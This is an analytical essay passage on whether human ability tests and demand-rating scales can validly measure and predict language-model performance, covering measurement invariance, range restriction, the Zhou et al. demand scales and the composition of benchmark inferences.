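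Google researchers Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), using the norms of the Wechsler adult scale. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (2025), Jaš found that IQ-style scores rose steeply in newer models. The figures for GPT-4 are therefore out of date, but higher scores don't make the human norms any more suitable for machines.

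### How much invariance a comparison needs

Invariance often fails between groups of people too. Sühr and colleagues accept that an item can work differently in two cultures because its words have different meanings. Psychologists do not usually abandon the test when this happens. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how test designers can use statistical models to find biased items and revise them. Defenders of human tests can therefore fairly reject a demand for perfect invariance. But this repair requires enough unbiased items to compare the others with, and nobody yet knows which items are unbiased for language models.

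Another reply is that many comparisons are about performance, not what produces it. Ye and colleagues use "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that the model has the psychological state behind the same pattern in people. Google DeepMind has a similar rule of ignoring how a system works. An employer who wants documents checked may not care whether the model and a human checker use the same ability. This weaker reading avoids many of the objections, but it gives up much of what makes a human test attractive. If a score only describes the model's answers on that test, the evidence that people who score high do well elsewhere no longer applies to the model.

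Varying the tasks can restore some of that evidence. If a model's reasoning score stays about the same when testers move the blank, change the alphabet and switch from pictures to text, practice on one format is less likely to explain the score. This is probably the most useful substitute for a full invariance study today, because testers can do it with a single model. It cannot rule out an advantage that the model has on every version.

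What an evaluator can say without invariance therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answered 79% of these verbal questions correctly | Correct marking |
| A model solves more of these puzzles than most adults | The same puzzles and a fair sample of adults |
| Model A reasons better than model B | A test that works the same way in both models |
| A model's reasoning improved more than a student's | Equal loadings in people and models |
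| A model has an IQ of 125, or a better working memory than most people | Equal loadings and intercepts in people and models |

The first two claims do not require invariance, so Google DeepMind's proposed human baselines would be informative even if every test worked differently in machines. The third does not require a comparison with people, but Sühr and colleagues warn that tests may work differently from one model to another. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law could raise its average without making it more generally intelligent. The last two claims do not yet have enough support.

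Evaluators could start by giving people the same text versions of the tests that models take. Hou and colleagues had no human results for their text versions, so they cannot tell how much of the gap between people and models comes from rewriting the tasks. If people also made many errors on the rewritten Stroop task, the rewriting would explain part of the gap.

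## Whether ability scores predict performance on new tasks

A test that works differently in people and machines can still be useful if its scores predict how a system will do on tasks it has not tried. Employers use human ability tests mainly to make such predictions, and they have decades of evidence about how well these tests predict performance. Researchers have only recently begun to collect similar evidence for AI, mostly from exam-style questions.

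### What ability tests predict about workers

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, and for two decades many psychologists quoted about 0.5. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31. If both measures follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants is the better worker about 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.31.

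The dispute is mostly about a correction for range restriction. Researchers can measure job performance only in people who got the job. If the employer hired the top scorers on a test, the employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, and the correlation among employees is too low. The usual correction is

$$r_c=\frac{rU}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation among employees and $U$ is how many times wider the spread of scores is among applicants. Suppose that test scores correlate 0.24 with supervisors' ratings, and that allowing for the unreliability of those ratings raises this to 0.31. If applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as employees', the correction raises the correlation again, to 0.44. If the two groups vary equally, it stays at 0.31.

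Sackett and colleagues argued that most of the studies had tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test. Earlier researchers had still applied a large correction to these studies. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that current employees can also be a restricted group, because employers hire on things related to ability, such as education, and because weak workers leave. They are right, but this indirect selection often has little effect. If an employer takes the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.3 with the test, the spread of test scores narrows by only about 3%. The lower estimate therefore seems more credible, unless employers selected very strongly on something close to the test.

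An employer can use either figure without knowing whether g is a cause or an index. Range restriction also affects comparisons of AI systems. If a buyer compares only the few best models, benchmark scores will probably predict less about those models than they do across all models.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The most developed attempt to predict AI performance from abilities is *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), whose senior author is Hernández-Orallo. Its method rates how demanding each question is on 18 scales.

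| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural, social, formal and applied sciences, everyday knowledge |
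| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the task is, how long it would take a competent person |

A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Demand ratings run from 0 (none) to 5 or more. In the Sally–Anne puzzle, for example, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

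GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The ability is essentially the level at which success falls to 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

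Unlike an average score, this estimate does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times each would push its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its estimated ability would stay the same. The estimate also uses only one model's results, whereas factor analysis needs results from many models.

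The ratings also show what a benchmark score can be expected to predict. Zhou and colleagues say that a benchmark measures an ability well if its questions require a fair amount of it on average, cover a wide range of levels, and require little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met this standard. One set of civil-service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but the demands that varied enough to count were knowledge of applied and social science. The researchers chose the exact cut-offs, but a benchmark would have to be quite narrow to pass any similar rule.

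### A prediction worked by hand

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an estimated ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. Olympiad problems from OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

To turn these numbers into a forecast, assume for illustration that the chance of meeting a demand $d$ with an ability $a$ is

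$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5(d-a)}}.$$

For the GSM8K problem, the model's chances of meeting the three demands are 98%, over 99% and over 99%. If it has to meet each demand separately, the forecast is the product of these chances, 97%. For an olympiad problem with demands of 5, 5 and 4, the chances are 32%, 26% and 57%, and their product is 5%. If only the lowest chance mattered, the forecast would be 26%. The model solved 90.5% of GSM8K and 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard.

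The forecast gets the broad difference right, but on hard problems it depends heavily on the rule for combining abilities. Kovacs and Conway make a similar assumption in their theory of human intelligence, where they multiply the chances of passing each domain. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used machine learning to derive the rule from each model's results.

The profiles can also explain results that look inconsistent. The same model solved 61.8% of OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% of GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark. GPQA demands less reasoning but also requires knowledge of natural and applied science. Someone who treated both as tests of reasoning would mistake the lower GPQA score for a weakness in reasoning.

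### How accurate the predictions are

For each model, the researchers trained a program on the model's successes and failures on some questions, along with each question's 19 ratings. The program then predicted the model's results on other questions. The researchers compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead of its ratings. One was a version of Meta's Llama model trained for the purpose, and the other used a numerical summary of the question's words.

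The table gives the results from the earlier preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Each figure is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. A program scores 0.5 if it guesses or if it predicts the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

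| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the ratings are no better than the others on familiar tasks, but they are more accurate on new ones. This may be because the ratings capture something general about difficulty, while the other programs partly learn which words go with success in a particular benchmark. On new benchmarks, the demand-based program's predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. The demand-based program took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

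The ratings predict the performance of reasoning models less well than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.740 for the trained Llama. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704, although the ratings still gave much more realistic probabilities. Zhou and colleagues think that predictions get worse on new benchmarks mainly because the training questions cover too few combinations of demands. For the strongest models, they also point to a shortage of very hard questions. If o1 fails few questions at any level, it is hard to see how its failure rate changes with level. Both explanations are plausible, but confirming them would take more varied and harder questions, and frontier models in 2026 are considerably stronger than o1.

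In the study, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped mark the answers and was one of the models tested. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions because the two AI markers did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. Predictions were similarly accurate when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, so the main result does not seem to depend on GPT-4o's ratings.

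A more basic limitation is that the program doesn't use the ability scores. It learns directly how each model's success varies with the tasks' demands. The result therefore shows that ratings of tasks predict performance, but it doesn't directly show that a published profile of abilities does. A user can compare a profile with a task's demands, as in the example above, but Zhou and colleagues say that a trained program is better. Training one requires a model's results on thousands of rated questions.

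### What the scales owe to theories of human cognition

The names of the scales come largely from research on people. Zhou and colleagues trace the 11 general abilities to Thurstone's primary mental abilities, the CHC hierarchy, studies of animal cognition and lists of topics in AI research. Hernández-Orallo and others had combined these into 14 abilities, and Zhou's team adapted seven of them, splitting some into narrower ones. They left out auditory processing because the models read text, and also left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about machines.

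The structure is based much less on human psychology. In CHC, two abilities are distinct if people's scores on them separate in a factor analysis. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not the other, even if the two always rise and fall together in people or in current models. They do not need a general factor or assume that humans and machines share a structure, so a critic of CHC could accept their scales without giving up any objection to CHC.

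Accurate predictions do not show that this list of abilities is the right one. The preprint states that 11 broader scales, or only the six most informative ones, predict about as well as the full set. The journal version states that no subset comes close to the full catalogue in predictive or explanatory power. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the full catalogue's advantage is mostly in explanation. The researchers also expect an important part of the accuracy to come from how unusual a task is, how long it is and how easily its answer can be guessed. None of these is a cognitive ability, so a program could predict quite well even if the abilities on the list were badly chosen.

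### Tying the levels to the human population

Each level is meant to have the same meaning on every scale. Roughly one person in ten can solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The formal definition puts a question at level $l$ if $l$ is the highest number for which 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people would include someone who solves it. "Highest" should presumably be "lowest", because larger groups would also meet the 95% threshold.

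When the scales were designed, nobody had checked these proportions against test results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so, using questions with known human success rates from the PISA and TIMSS school assessments, the UK Biobank health study and two other sources. Because the test-takers do not represent the world population, the researchers asked a language model to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly. They gave it the question, its success rate and a description of the test-takers, and asked it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

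If $p$ is that estimated share, the question's level is

$$L=-\log_B p,$$

where $B$ is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If 8% of the world could solve a question, its level is 1.1 with $B=10$ but 1.8 with $B=4$. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate $B$ for each scale, so that the same level represents the same share of people on all of them. They report that current AI stands higher on knowledge than on the other scales when compared with people.

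They tested the method by having the language model use one group's test results to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. This check is useful, but it does not cover the hardest step, which is generalizing from people who took a test to people who have never taken one. Nobody has the true figure for the whole world, so the language model's estimate could be wrong in a way that no check on the existing samples would reveal. The top levels are particularly uncertain because school tests contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer.

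Even a perfect calibration would not solve the problem of measurement invariance. It would show how rare a skill is among people, but a question that few people can answer may be easy for a model that was trained on the solution.

### Predicting scores on held-out tasks

Kearns tested whether capability estimates can predict a model's score on whole tasks left out of the analysis, and compared them with observational scaling laws, a method Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. That method uses principal component analysis to compress a model's scores on several benchmarks into a few numbers, then puts those numbers into an equation that predicts the model's score on another task.

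Kearns's model, which allows for both model size and measurement error, made smaller errors on the held-out tasks than the rival method. Kearns argues that the rival method treats everything in a score as capability. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, for example, would distort the capability estimate and therefore the prediction for the next task. This argument gives a good reason to expect the result, and it suggests that thinking about constructs can improve prediction as well as explanation. But the two methods also handle model size differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from allowing for measurement error.

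Both methods also base their estimates on many models at once. Zhou and colleagues object that such estimates go out of date as the population of models changes. Their method avoids this problem but needs far more results from each model.

### When one result supports another claim

Predicting a model's scores on new benchmarks does not show how well it will work in practice. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines arguments that move from one to the other. For example, a company might reason that a model scores well on a broad test, so it has general reasoning ability, so a product built on it will do legal research well, and lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes. The test score is evidence only about the model's answers on the test, but the argument also covers the product's output, the work after lawyers review it, and what happens to clients.

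Reynolds argues that an argument isn't necessarily well supported just because each of its steps is. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its answers on a legal benchmark, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 80% of an AI tool's errors. Together, these results suggest that 2% of the model's answers will reach clients with an error. But if the lawyers in that study were checking an older tool whose mistakes were obvious, they might catch only 30% of the new model's mistakes. In that case, 7% of answers would reach clients with an error, even though both studies were correct.

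To find such gaps, Reynolds proposes checking whether the end of one step matches the start of the next in five respects: the system or work being measured, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the time period. The analyst also has to check that the studies' assumptions are compatible, and to carry the studies' uncertainty through to the conclusion. Two studies that both mention "legal reasoning" may fail the matching check if one tested a model alone on supplied texts and the other tested a product that searches for its own sources.

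The underlying problem is that the same evidence can support conflicting predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but calling emeralds grue predicts that those first examined after the date will be blue. Similarly, if a model correctly answers legal questions that include the relevant law, it may be good at legal reasoning or only at answering questions about a text it has been given. An evaluator couldn't tell which by asking more questions of the same kind, and would have to vary the task, for example by making the model find the relevant law itself.

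A defender of existing validity theory can object that this adds nothing, since a complete argument for a test's use should already state what connects its steps. Reynolds accepts that the theory can accommodate the principle, and claims only to make the connections easier to check when different organisations produce the evidence. This contribution is modest but practical, because a developer usually runs the benchmark and a customer sees the finished work, so neither is placed to notice that the benchmark results and the work don't fit together. Reynolds does not specify how much evidence is enough, which still depends on how serious a mistake would be.

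In the same check of the demand scales, Zhou and colleagues changed the benchmark but kept the rest much the same. The questions were all text with definite answers, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or hard to mark. An office assistant may have to work for hours, use other software and deal with a request that has no single right answer. The accuracy of 0.747 is therefore of little use to an employer who wants to know how well an assistant would handle such work.

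### Ability profiles and work in deployment

Zhou and colleagues, Romero and colleagues, and Kearns all evaluated their methods on test questions or benchmark scores. None of them compared an AI system's ability profile with how well it later did a job. Researchers have made this comparison for people, though imperfectly, using workers' test scores and their supervisors' ratings.

In a comparable study of AI, researchers would record predictions from the profiles before deployment and then check them against the finished work. They would also have to compare the profiles with simpler predictors, such as a system's average benchmark score. Reynolds points out that a firm can skip the benchmark and run its own trial. If a system handles 80 of 100 typical past cases correctly, the firm can expect a success rate of roughly 71% to 87% on similar cases, without any theory of abilities. A profile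 would be more valuable for requests that nobody can sample in advance. To test profiles on these, researchers would have to collect the requests as they arrive, rate their demands before the system answers, and find a reliable way to judge the results.
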